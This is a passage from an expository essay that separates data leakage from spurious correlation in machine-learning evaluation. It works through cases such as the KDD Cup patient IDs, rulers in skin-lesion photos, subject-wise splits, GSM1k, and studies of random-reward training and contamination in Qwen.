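The terms have overlapped from the start. Shortcut researchers often speak of "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see one. They treat Hans as the standard example of a shortcut. But by data miners' definitions, Hans benefited from a leak. The faces helped him only because the questioners knew the answers, so the answer reached him during the test through a channel that would not exist for a question nobody had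 solved.

### The argument for two concepts

With so much overlap, it is fair to ask whether there are two faults here or only two research communities. The case for two faults goes like this:

1. A test score supports a claim about future cases only if no information about the test items shaped the model, and only if the relations between features and labels in the test data also hold in the target population.
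2. These conditions are independent, so either can fail while the other holds.
3. Leakage breaks the condition about test items, and reliance on a spurious correlation makes the score misleading when the condition about the population fails.
4. Each fault therefore occurs without the other. Evidence that a model is free of one says nothing about the other, and a remedy for one may leave the other untouched.

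The independence of the conditions is the easiest part to defend. The gap between a test score and performance in real use always splits into two pieces:

score − performance in use = (score − performance on new cases from the same source) + (performance on new cases from the same source − performance in use).

We can call the two pieces the same-source gap and the transfer gap. If the two invented classifiers are used on patients like those in the shifted test, classifier A, which has the leak, has a same-source gap of 76 − 70 = 6 points and a transfer gap of zero. Classifier B, which has the shortcut, has a same-source gap of zero and a transfer gap of 90 − 50 = 40 points. The equation is true of any model, and it doesn't link the size of one gap to the size of the other.

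*Confound-leakage* describes how trying to remove one fault can introduce the other. Suppose researchers want a model to detect attention-deficit disorder from speech while ignoring depression, which often occurs alongside it. They can use a standard statistical correction to remove the influence of depression from the inputs. But when they train a nonlinear model on the corrected data, the correction itself can leak information. This is a good reason to check for both faults after every repair. The conditions are still independent, since a team could satisfy or violate either one alone.

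The claim that leakage breaks the condition about test items is much weaker. It holds for duplicates, patients with images on both sides of the split, and averages that include the test rows, but not for illegitimate features.

### A leak that a fresh sample does not reveal

*Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes a 2008 competition in which teams had to detect pneumonia that patients had caught in hospital. The hospital records contained the answer as a diagnosis code, so the organisers deleted every occurrence of that code but changed nothing else, which created a new clue. If a record was marked as concerning a medical condition but listed none, its only codes must have been for pneumonia. Rosset and colleagues, who won, estimated that this clue alone gave an AUC of 0.84. Their winning entry scored 0.88, and the second-placed team scored 0.83.

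The training data contained no test records. The organisers could have taken another ten thousand records from the same database, deleted the codes in the same way, and got the same scores. A hospital could not have got those scores on patients with undiagnosed pneumonia, because their records have no deleted diagnosis codes. The same-source gap was zero or close to it, and all the inflation was in the transfer gap, as were Classifier B's 40 points.

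A team could also benefit from the clue without noticing it. In one experiment, a logistic regression that treated the number of diagnosis codes as an ordinary quantity had an AUC of 0.80. When Rosset and colleagues treated each number as a separate category, so that "no codes" could have its own weight, the AUC rose to 0.88. An automatic system for constructing features also reached 0.88, without any instructions about the missing codes.

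Claudia Perlich, one of the winners, gives another example in Data Skeptic's interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*. Researchers at Amazon wanted to predict which customers would buy jewellery from what they had bought in other categories. The model correctly identified people who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. Customers enter the database by buying something, so anyone with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. Perlich points out that a test set drawn from such data "has the exact same problem", and every further customer in the database would confirm the pattern. The pattern disappears once the analysts use purchases up to a certain date to predict later ones.

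A test on fresh data from the same source therefore cannot define leakage. It exposes leaks into training, but a model that uses an illegitimate feature passes it as easily as a model that uses a shortcut. The missing codes and the empty shopping baskets differ from the hospital's corner mark in how the value got there. In the competition and the shop, the outcome came first and affected the inputs. The hospital's machine would have printed the same mark on a healthy patient's X-ray. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the data were produced, which no score can show.

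### Objections to the distinction

What counts as "intended" depends on the user, as in the example of the birds sorted by habitat, and anyone who wants to keep the two concepts has to account for this. A critic might conclude that a spurious correlation is just one that somebody dislikes, whereas leakage is an objective error.

But leakage also depends on the user. Rosset and colleagues tie it to what is legitimate for a particular problem, and they allow a feature that has no causal link with the outcome, as long as it is available and useful when the prediction has to be made. Apicella and colleagues add the case of transductive learning, in which a model has to label a fixed set of items that its makers already hold. Suppose archivists have 10,000 scanned letters, label 1,000 by hand, and want a model to label only the other 9,000. If they compute an average brightness from all 10,000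 scans before training, they include the test items in the preprocessing. This is acceptable because the model will only be used on those same scans.

Both terms need a stated use, but spurious correlation depends on it more. An auditor can establish whether a particular record was in the training file without knowing what the model is for, and needs the purpose only to decide whether the record's presence matters. To judge whether a correlation is spurious, the auditor must first have a purpose and a population, because a relation can hold in one population and not in another.

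A more serious objection is that both faults are mismatches between the test and the use, and that no further distinction is needed. Kapoor and Narayanan's shared cause and shared effect amount to this view. The shared effect is real, but the shared cause is harder to accept for plain duplicates. When a test X-ray is also in the training set, the model stores the correct answer for that image. Someone could call the link between the image and the label "ill" spurious, but the patient is ill, and the image would deserve the same label at any hospital. The only problem is that testing the model on this image doesn't show whether it can read a new one.

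"Mismatch" is also too broad a category for someone who has to fix a model. Both invented classifiers have a mismatch, but testing them on new patients from the same two hospitals would reveal only A's. The category may be enough for a scientist deciding whether to believe a published claim, and Kapoor and Narayanan wrote for that scientist.

#### Does "the same distribution" mean anything for a language model?

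The argument above depends on the idea of new cases from the same source. This is clear enough for X-rays, where next month's patients at the same hospitals would qualify, but even there it is an approximation. According to DataEval's documentation, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models, although nobody had meant to change anything.

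The assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution holds much less well for language models, because a benchmark of exam questions is not a random sample of the web text they are trained on.

Part of the distinction still holds. Whether a test item was in the training text is a question of fact if the copy is exact, and a matter of degree if someone has reworded it. "New items from the same source" can mean items that the benchmark's own procedure would produce, such as more murder mysteries in the style of MuSR. The target population is harder to define. A claim that a model "can reason" or "can program" does not specify which cases it covers, so nobody can check whether a relation in the benchmark also holds in those cases. This is a fault in the claim, and the person making it can fix it by specifying, for example, which programs the model can write and for whom.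 Until they do, the objection that a benchmark score rests on a spurious correlation is equally vague.

### Three questions for hard cases

Because leakage can enter through training or through the inputs, two conditions are not enough to sort the difficult cases. Three questions do better:

- **Training:** did information about these test items reach training?
- **Timing:** would the feature exist, with this value, when the prediction has to be made?
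- **Population:** does the feature's relation to the label hold in the target population?

A case is leakage if it fails the training or timing question, and a spurious correlation if it fails only the population question. The answers depend on how the model is used, so the table states a use for each case.

| Case and assumed use | Training: did test information get in? | Timing: would the feature be there? | Population: does the relation hold? |
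|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drugs, for finding undiagnosed patients | No | No | Yes, among patients in general |
| Rulers beside moles, for photographs taken at home | No | No | No |
| Patient numbers, for screening at other clinics | No | Not with this meaning | No |
| One person's recordings on both sides of the split, for diagnosing new patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Practice on the test's type of task, for claims about general ability | About the task, not the items | Depends on the use | Depends on the claim |

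#### Blood-pressure drugs

The model that predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for high blood pressure shows why timing needs a separate question. A perfect split would not expose the error, and neither would a test at a hospital on another continent, because patients who take these drugs mostly have the condition there too. The relation is stable and has a sound causal explanation. The population question would also catch the error if the target population were defined as undiagnosed patients, none of whom takes the drugs, but people are only likely to define it so carefully once they have thought about timing.

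Rosset and colleagues encountered a subtler version in their own work for IBM. To predict which companies would buy IBM products, they added the text of the companies' websites to the inputs, but they had only the current websites, not the versions from before the purchases. The name of an IBM product, Websphere, predicted purchases of Websphere well, presumably because companies mention the software they already have. The researchers deleted the obvious words by hand and admitted that less obvious traces could remain.

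#### Rulers beside moles

Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist at Stanford, helped to build a well-known system that classified skin lesions after training on about 129,000 images. In an interview with The Daily Beast, he explained that dermatologists tended to measure a lesion with a ruler only when it worried them. The system was therefore more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. (The article gives no figure for how much this contributed to its accuracy.)

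Writers classify the ruler case in different ways. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* calls the ruler a confounder, while teachers of data mining use it as an example of leakage. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) treats the ink dots that dermatologists draw on skin as a potential source of spurious correlation because, like the ruler, the dots may correlate with how serious a lesion looks.

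They can all be right, because the answer depends on when the model runs. If people photograph their own moles at home, the photo has no ruler, or has one for no medical reason, and the feature fails on both timing and population. If the model runs in a clinic after the dermatologist has examined and measured the mole, the ruler is present and predicts cancer as well as it did in the training data. The model then passes all three questions, and its test score is a good forecast of how it will perform in the clinic.

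The three questions establish whether a score can be trusted as a forecast, but the forecast may still be useless if it only repeats what the user already knows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 moles are malignant, and that a dermatologist uses a ruler to measure 90 of the malignant ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A model that relies only on the presence of the ruler classifies 900 moles correctly (90 + 810), so its accuracy is 90%, but it finds none of the ten cancers that the dermatologist overlooked. It reproduces the dermatologist's opinion, much like the sepsis models that relied on orders for blood cultures.

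Other marks carry a doctor's judgement in the same way. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a study in which surgical ink raised a network's melanoma scores and its rate of false alarms, and another in which a hip-fracture detector benefited from information on which scans staff had marked "urgent". Skin images seem especially rich in such clues. According to *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, Bissoto and colleagues found that classifiers stayed accurate on two collections of skin images even after the researchers removed the lesions.

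#### Patient numbers in the KDD Cup

In 2008 the organisers of the KDD Cup, a long-running data-mining competition, supplied data from the mammograms of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Software had marked suspicious spots in the images and described each by 117 numbers, whose meaning the organisers did not explain. The winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues, noticed that the patients' identification numbers fell into groups with very different rates of cancer (*Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008).

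| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the competition's test data. One task was to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy, and a single patient with cancer disqualified the list. The winners' models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients without the numbers, but got to around 1,100 with them. The team submitted a list of 1,020. The numbers helped much less on the other task, ranking the suspicious spots, where they improved the score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 in the team's own tests.

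A patient number may seem a clear case of leakage, but Rosset and colleagues, the winners, write that this is "not entirely obvious" and depends on why a patient was in her group. If she was there because she had cancer, for instance because the group came from a treatment centre, the number is leakage because it reveals a diagnosis that would not be known at prediction time. If the groups were regions where cancer is more or less common, a model for use across those regions could legitimately use the region, although it would be more sensible to record it directly.

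The KDD winners guessed that the groups were different institutions. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to include more patients with cancer. If so, the relation existed only because of how they had put the dataset together, and it would not hold for any future patient. In Zech's study, by contrast, recognising the hospital would still have helped with next year's patients at Mount Sinai and the NIH.

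Deleting the patient number would not have solved the problem. Perlich and colleagues used only the non-cancerous spots, so that signs of disease could not help, and tried to predict each patient's group from the 117 image features. The AUC was 0.865 for the group with the lowest numbers and 0.75 for the group with the highest. They conclude that any reasonable model could infer the group to some extent, and that every competition entry was probably overrated, including those from teams that never looked at the numbers.

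In this case, the distinction between leakage and spurious correlation fails. The data contained each patient's group twice, in a column of identification numbers and in slight differences between the images. Most people would call the column an illegitimate feature, while the image differences look exactly like the hospital signatures that shortcut researchers study. Both had the same cause, and a team that removed the column as leakage would have felt safer even though the shortcut remained in the images.

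#### Recognising the person instead of the disease

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini et al., 2017) examines studies that diagnose illness from phones and wearable sensors. These studies often have many recordings from each of a few people. A record-wise split assigns recordings to training and testing at random, so the same person appears in both sets, while a subject-wise split keeps all of a person's recordings in one set.

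They explain the danger with four imaginary people and one feature, walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each has ten recordings. After a record-wise split, a model can learn that anyone walking at exactly 0.4 is healthy, because nobody else walks at that speed, and it scores 100%. After a subject-wise split, it has to rely on slower walkers being ill more often, so it gets the slower healthy person and the faster patient wrong and scores about 50%.

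By the three questions, this is leakage that works through a shortcut. Labels from people in the test set leaked into training, and the model used them to learn a rule based on identity, which doesn't work for people it hasn't seen. If the model is used to monitor the same people over time, identity is useful information and the verdict changes. Saeb and colleagues say such a study should split each person's data by time, training on earlier recordings and testing on later ones.

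Their real-data experiment differs slightly from the walking example. They used phone recordings of 30 volunteers sitting, standing, walking, climbing stairs and lying down, and trained a model to name the activity. With two volunteers, the error was 2% after a record-wise split and 27% after a subject-wise one. With all 30, the record-wise error was still about 2%, and the subject-wise error fell to between 7% and 9%. Every volunteer did every activity, so recognising the volunteer could not reveal the answer. The model must have gained from having seen how that particular person walks and climbs, which is valid knowledge about that person. The leak therefore inflated the score without any shortcut from identity to label. In a diagnostic study, where all of a person's recordings have the same label, the model can benefit both from familiarity with the person's data and from linking identity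 to label.

Two reviewers of the paper published their disagreements with it. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Max Little argues that the random split is not at fault. If each person's recordings cluster around that person's own typical values and are otherwise independent, a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution, as the theory requires. A subject-wise split makes the distributions differ, because the people in the test set have clusters that the training set lacks. Some of the higher error under a subject-wise split could come from training the model on too little variety.

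Little's mathematics is sound for future recordings of the same people. But when a clinic diagnoses new patients, their clusters are missing from the training set, as they are in a subject-wise split. In a simulation, Saeb and colleagues generated ten new people and measured the models' true error on them. The subject-wise estimate was close to it, and the record-wise estimate was far too low. Little dismisses the simulation as a toy built to highlight the flaw, which is fair, but his own model also rests on chosen assumptions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the model will be used on people it was trained on or on new people. Little's point about variety explains why the gap was so wide with two volunteers, when the subject-wise model had only one person to learn from.

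Little's stronger argument is that a better split does not repair the model. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the ill ones, a model can pick up signs of age and will still pass a subject-wise test. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agrees with Saeb on testing with new patients, but he also agrees with Little that a different split can measure a confounder's effect without removing the confounder from the data. Little's reply therefore supports the distinction, because in his example a subject-wise split would stop the leak but leave the spurious correlation with age. Little himself notes, however, that data miners call all such confounders "leakages".

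Researchers can measure how much a model depends on recognising people. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) proposed shuffling the diagnoses person by person, so that all of one person's recordings get the same random label. Because the shuffled labels contain no information about the disease, a model that still averages better than chance after a record-wise split must be recognising people. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used this kind of shuffle on recordings of children's movements and confirmed that identity had inflated the record-wise results. Classifiers trained to identify which child was moving were right every time.

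The mistake is common. Almost half of the studies that Saeb and colleagues reviewed used record-wise splits. A later review, *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, describes two studies that pooled all their participants' days of data before splitting them at random.

#### Practising the type of task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe a practice that fits neither data leakage nor spurious correlation well. Because developers of language models know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, many add training material that resembles the tasks, such as exam-style questions with four options, without including any actual test items. They call this practice training on the test task and do not regard it as misconduct, whereas they do regard contamination as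 misconduct.

One study compared models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of compute, the newer ones scored higher. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each benchmark, that advantage disappeared. On these two tests, at least, the newer models seem to have been better prepared rather than more capable.

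The training question is hard to answer here because information about the test reached training, but information about its items did not. A fresh set of questions from the same examiners would produce the same ranking. On timing, some of what a model learns from practice, such as how to choose among four options, will be of no use later, because a doctor asking about a difficult patient won't supply the options. Other skills, such as setting out a calculation in steps, will be useful every day. On population, the answer depends on the claim. It can be true that a well-practised model answers 80% of such exam questions, but the claim that it knows more medicine than another model can be false even if both scores are accurate, because the two had different amounts of practice.

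Practising the task can therefore make a comparison of scores misleading even when each score alone is not. There is also no sharp line between it and soft contamination. Researchers rewrote MuSR's mysteries for Olmo 3. If they had instead invented new mysteries in the same style, the model might have gained nearly as much, but the training would have counted as practising the task under these definitions.

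## Experiments that tell the two apart

Researchers cannot tell from a score alone which fault produced it. To find out, they change one thing, such as the training data, the test items or part of the input, and measure how the score changes. The table lists seven such tests and the result to expect under each fault.

| Test | If test items leaked into training | If the model uses a shortcut | What can blur the result |
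|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and retrain | Score falls | Score holds | Reworded copies may remain, and a smaller training set can lower the score by itself |
| Fresh same-source test | Score falls | Score holds | The new items may be harder or easier than the old ones |
| Shifted test | No fall beyond that on the fresh test | Score falls | A new population lowers most models' scores |
| Partial-input baseline | Near chance, if the baseline's own training data are clean | Above chance | The cue exists, but the full model may not use it |
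| Edit the suspected feature | Little change, unless the edit disguises the item | Answers follow the feature | The edit may damage the input in other ways |
| Truncated-question probe | Model completes old questions but not new ones | Model completes neither | Some endings are easy to guess, and the probe misses reworded copies |
| Reword the questions | Score falls | Score may fall | The result fits both faults |

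The leakage column covers only leaks into training. Illegitimate features, such as the missing diagnosis codes in the pneumonia competition, usually behave like shortcuts in these tests.

A shifted test alone can't separate leakage from spurious correlation, because a model that memorised test items does worse on any items it has not seen. Testing first on fresh items from the same source removes the effect of memorised items, so any further fall in performance on the shifted test must have another cause.

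Rewording a question is the least informative of the seven experiments, because leakage and spurious correlation can both make a model fail it. A model that has memorised the question may not give the right answer when the wording changes. A model that subtracts whenever a question contains the word "left" also fails if the new wording drops that word. A new question in the original style separates the two, because the first model has no memorised answer to it, while the second can still rely on the word "left".

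### New questions in the old style

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, the best-known fresh same-source test for a language-model benchmark. GSM1k was built to match GSM8K and has 1,205 new school mathematics problems, all written by people without help from language models.

If the new problems were harder than the old ones, a lower score would prove nothing, so the researchers put most of their work into matching the difficulty. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that also took that many. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this and a further quality check. The researchers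 dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

The researchers then checked how closely the new GSM1k problems matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old can solve very few problems from either set.

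Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap in almost every version and size. The leading models of 2024, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or none.

A gap on well-matched new problems points to leakage. As a second check, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. We would not expect this link if a shortcut caused the gaps. But nearly two-thirds of the variation in the models' ranks remains unexplained, and test items in the training data are not the only possible cause. A developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best GSM8K score would also create a gap.

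But a small gap doesn't prove that the training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. This fits the earlier algebra, in which a model with a true accuracy of 95% gains only one point if 20% of the test leaks.

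Models with a large gap could still reason. Phi-2's accuracy fell 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

### Altering the old questions

Changing existing problems is faster than writing 1,205 new ones by hand. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers. Models generally scored lower when only the numbers changed. Their scores fell much further when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

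An invented problem shows why these two changes test different things. Ana has 12 eggs and uses 3 in each of 2 cakes. How many are left? The answer is 6.

- **New numbers:** Ana has 20 eggs and uses 4 in each of 3 cakes, so the answer is now 8. A model that remembers the old answer says 6. A model with a crude rule, such as "multiply the last two numbers and subtract", still gets it right.
- **An irrelevant sentence:** Ana has the original 12 eggs, but two of them are brown. The answer is still 6, so a model that recognises the problem can still give the answer it remembers. A model whose rule is to use every number in the question may subtract the brown eggs and say 4.

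A drop in score after the first change is therefore better evidence of memorization, and a drop after the second is better evidence of a brittle rule. Neither is conclusive, since new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The wrong answers are also useful evidence, because a model that keeps giving the original question's answer has probably memorized it.

Altered questions also test a narrower range than new ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in a problem covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned the solution to each template would pass a test of altered questions but might still fail on a problem with a new plot.

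Competitions supply newer pairs without extra work. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) publishes new problems every year, so for a model trained before the 2025 exam, the 2024 exam can serve as the old test and the 2025 exam as the fresh one. The drawback is that each year's set has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### Why did random rewards help Qwen?

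Such pairs became important in 2025 because of a strange result in reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics problems normally rewards answers that match an answer key. Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random instead. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of reward errors, reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

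Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the improvement had to come from something the model already had. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorised MATH-500 and learned to recall the solutions more reliably, or it might have been so good at mathematics that almost any training brought out its ability. They argued that if the second explanation were right, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen could not have seen.

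#### Half a question

In the first experiment, researchers gave each model the first 60% of a problem and counted how often the model wrote the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

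Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen, it correctly answered 2%.

The new benchmarks show how much a model can guess. When the researchers revealed 80% of each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, Qwen completed five and Llama completed three, because the endings were short and predictable. But guessing cannot explain the results on MATH-500. Qwen had almost certainly trained on many of that benchmark's problems. These results don't establish whether memory also caused the gain from random rewards.

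#### Arithmetic nobody had seen

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others, first with five-step problems and then with ten-step ones.

The answers were often long decimals, which the model almost never got exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit. For a model's answer *a* and a correct answer *b*, the reward was

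*r* = 1 − ½ min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 101 when the correct answer is 100 earns 0.495.

Qwen improved steadily when trained with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed when the researchers rewarded wrong answers. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination rather than mathematical ability.

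The experiment doesn't establish that much, because the new problems also require a different kind of mathematics from those in MATH-500. Qwen is good at competition mathematics and bad at ten-step calculations with decimals. Someone who believes that random rewards bring out existing ability would also expect random rewards to fail on a task the model does badly.

The paper also reports a third cause, the prompt format. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower on MATH-500 when its prompt followed the company's official chat format. Much of the gain from training only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without that format. Wu and colleagues also attribute the small, unsteady gains on five-step arithmetic to format.

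#### Gains without leaked questions

Later studies looked for gains where no test item could have leaked. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B random rewards and tested it on a set of logic problems called Operation. Although the truncated-question probe produced no exact completions on this set, random rewards raised accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6%, compared with 82.4% for correct rewards. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, random rewards cut accuracy from 45.2% to 32.7%. The researchers argue that random rewards help when a model can already solve a problem in at least some attempts.

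Their results don't fit that rule perfectly. On a set of puzzles where Qwen began at 1.5%, random rewards still raised its score to 10.2%. Rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly also added ten points on Operation. The probe detects only verbatim copies, so soft contamination remains possible.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards can produce gains outside the Qwen2.5 family too. In one run, a strong version of Llama rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 training steps, before training broke down. A small Qwen model that may have been contaminated did not improve in the same way. The researchers conclude that model strength matters, rather than contamination. But they state that both the original Llama model and the stronger version's teacher model show contamination on MATH-500, so memory could have contributed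 to this gain too.

Their theory also has a gap. If a model writes *G* answers and *n* of them are correct, a coin toss removes on average *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* units of the credit that the correct answers should have received. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units when half are correct and about 0.9 when either 15 or only one is correct. A strong model therefore loses little, but so does a model that is almost always wrong. A small loss also does not explain an improvement.

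The best evidence against a purely contamination-based explanation comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained saved versions of the open model OLMo-2, taken from different points in its training, with random rewards and tested them on newly generated school arithmetic problems. One version started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect varied widely across twelve versions from the same stage of training. Their average changes ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that 26.8-point gain, and only three versions gained more than ten points.

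The researchers also replaced the training questions with random strings of text. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23%. A model can't recall the answer to a meaningless question, so training must have changed its general way of answering.

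This rules out exact copies as the only cause of such gains, but training on similar problems could still explain them. The large gains appeared only after OLMo-2's developers had begun adding task-focused material to its training data, which may have included many problems of the same type.

#### Looking for the memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (January 2026) searched for memorised answers inside Qwen. They selected questions that the model got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. They then restored the weights in parts of layers 18 to 20 to their values from before that training. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench, their clean comparison, stayed at 70%.

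This fits the idea that those layers help retrieve memorised answers, but the choice of questions weakens this evidence. If researchers select questions because a model now gets them right, almost any disturbance to the model will make it get some of them wrong again. The original model also scored 78% on these questions in the same experiment, although they were supposed to be ones it had failed. Its earlier failures may have had more to do with how the researchers ran it than with what it had learned.

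Treating improvement as a sign of leakage also assumes the conclusion. Yan and colleagues classify MinervaMath as contaminated partly because scores on it changed so much, but in the truncated-question probe, Qwen completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems.

In another experiment, they built a detector for prompts that seemed to trigger memory, and weakened certain neurons whenever it fired. The model lost 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500. It lost none on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, but only because the detector never fired on those two benchmarks, which left the model unchanged.

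Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the studies use different prompts, models and training settings. Qwen had seen MATH-500, but random rewards can also help a model on problems it has not seen. Nobody has measured how much of the original 21-point gain came from memory. Researchers could measure this with a new set of problems matched to MATH-500 as carefully as GSM1k was to GSM8K. The closest evidence so far is that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, but this is only suggestive because that test has just 30 problems, all difficult.

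### Taking a fake-news collection apart

The Qwen studies compared benchmarks that differ in many ways. Verma's September 2026 audit of real and fake news articles used one collection for most of its tests and changed one thing at a time.

The first test was a partial-input baseline. A classifier given only each article's subject label achieved a perfect F1 of 1.000. Every real article had the label "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and every fake one had one of six other labels. This label is an illegitimate feature, because the people who assembled the collection labelled the two groups differently, and a new article would not come with such a label. The result shows that any model with access to the label could have classified the articles without using their text, but it is not evidence about models given only the text.

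For those, Verma removed the other two clues separately and then together:

| Change | F1 | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, nothing removed | 0.9935 | The starting point |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 | Mainly memorised articles |
| News agency's name removed | 0.9886 | One obvious spurious correlation |
| Both removed | 0.9814 | What the remaining text gives away |

Verma counts all three clues as leakage and reports that removing them lowers the score by 1.21 points. However, the starting model was never given the subject label, so that figure covers only the other two clues. Measured from the perfect score, the drop for all three is 1.86 points. By the definitions used here, the agency's name is a spurious correlation, since it is in the text when a reader receives it.

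Even the figure for duplicates reflects more than memorization. Nearly all the duplicates were fake articles, so removing them reduced the share of fake articles from 52% to 46%, and F1 depends on that share.

As a control, Verma shuffled the labels at random and reran the whole procedure. The AUC was 0.497, about what guessing would give, so a mistake in the testing code is unlikely to have produced the high scores.

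#### Date, topic and source

Splitting the articles by date barely affected the best simple model, whose average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9964. A split by date can reveal that a model was trained on data from the future, but the publishers' house styles hardly changed during the period, so the shortcut of relying on them worked as well as before.

Splitting by topic had a much larger effect. F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but most of that drop came from the lower share of fake articles in this test, 12% compared with 46% in the original one. The model caught 95% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real ones. At those rates, 1,000 articles with 120 fakes would produce 114 correct alarms and 48 false ones, while 1,000 articles with 460 fakes would produce 437 correct alarms and 30 false ones. When Verma matched the original share of fakes, F1 rose to 0.943. The change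 of topic may explain the remaining loss, though different topics also came from different sections of the publications.

Verma also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on the same articles, and this more powerful model did worse. It scored 0.9993 on the random split, but on new topics it flagged about three-quarters of the real articles as fake, and its F1 was 0.26. It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics, so the usual check during development did not reveal the problem. The pattern held in five runs with different random starting points, although Verma tried only one model design and did not tune its settings.

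On the political statements in LIAR, none of the models was as accurate as a program that always answers "real", which would be right 56% of the time. Their rankings were also close to chance. The models had not learned a general way to recognise falsehood. But LIAR differs from the news articles in publisher, length and kind of claim, so this test can't show how much each difference contributed to the poor results.

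### Proteins with many partners

The duplicates and the house style were separate problems in the news collection, but in protein research a leak can make a shortcut possible. Biologists want to predict whether two proteins bind, using only the proteins' sequences. In *Cracking the Black Box of Deep Sequence-Based Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) investigated why many models seemed to do this so well.

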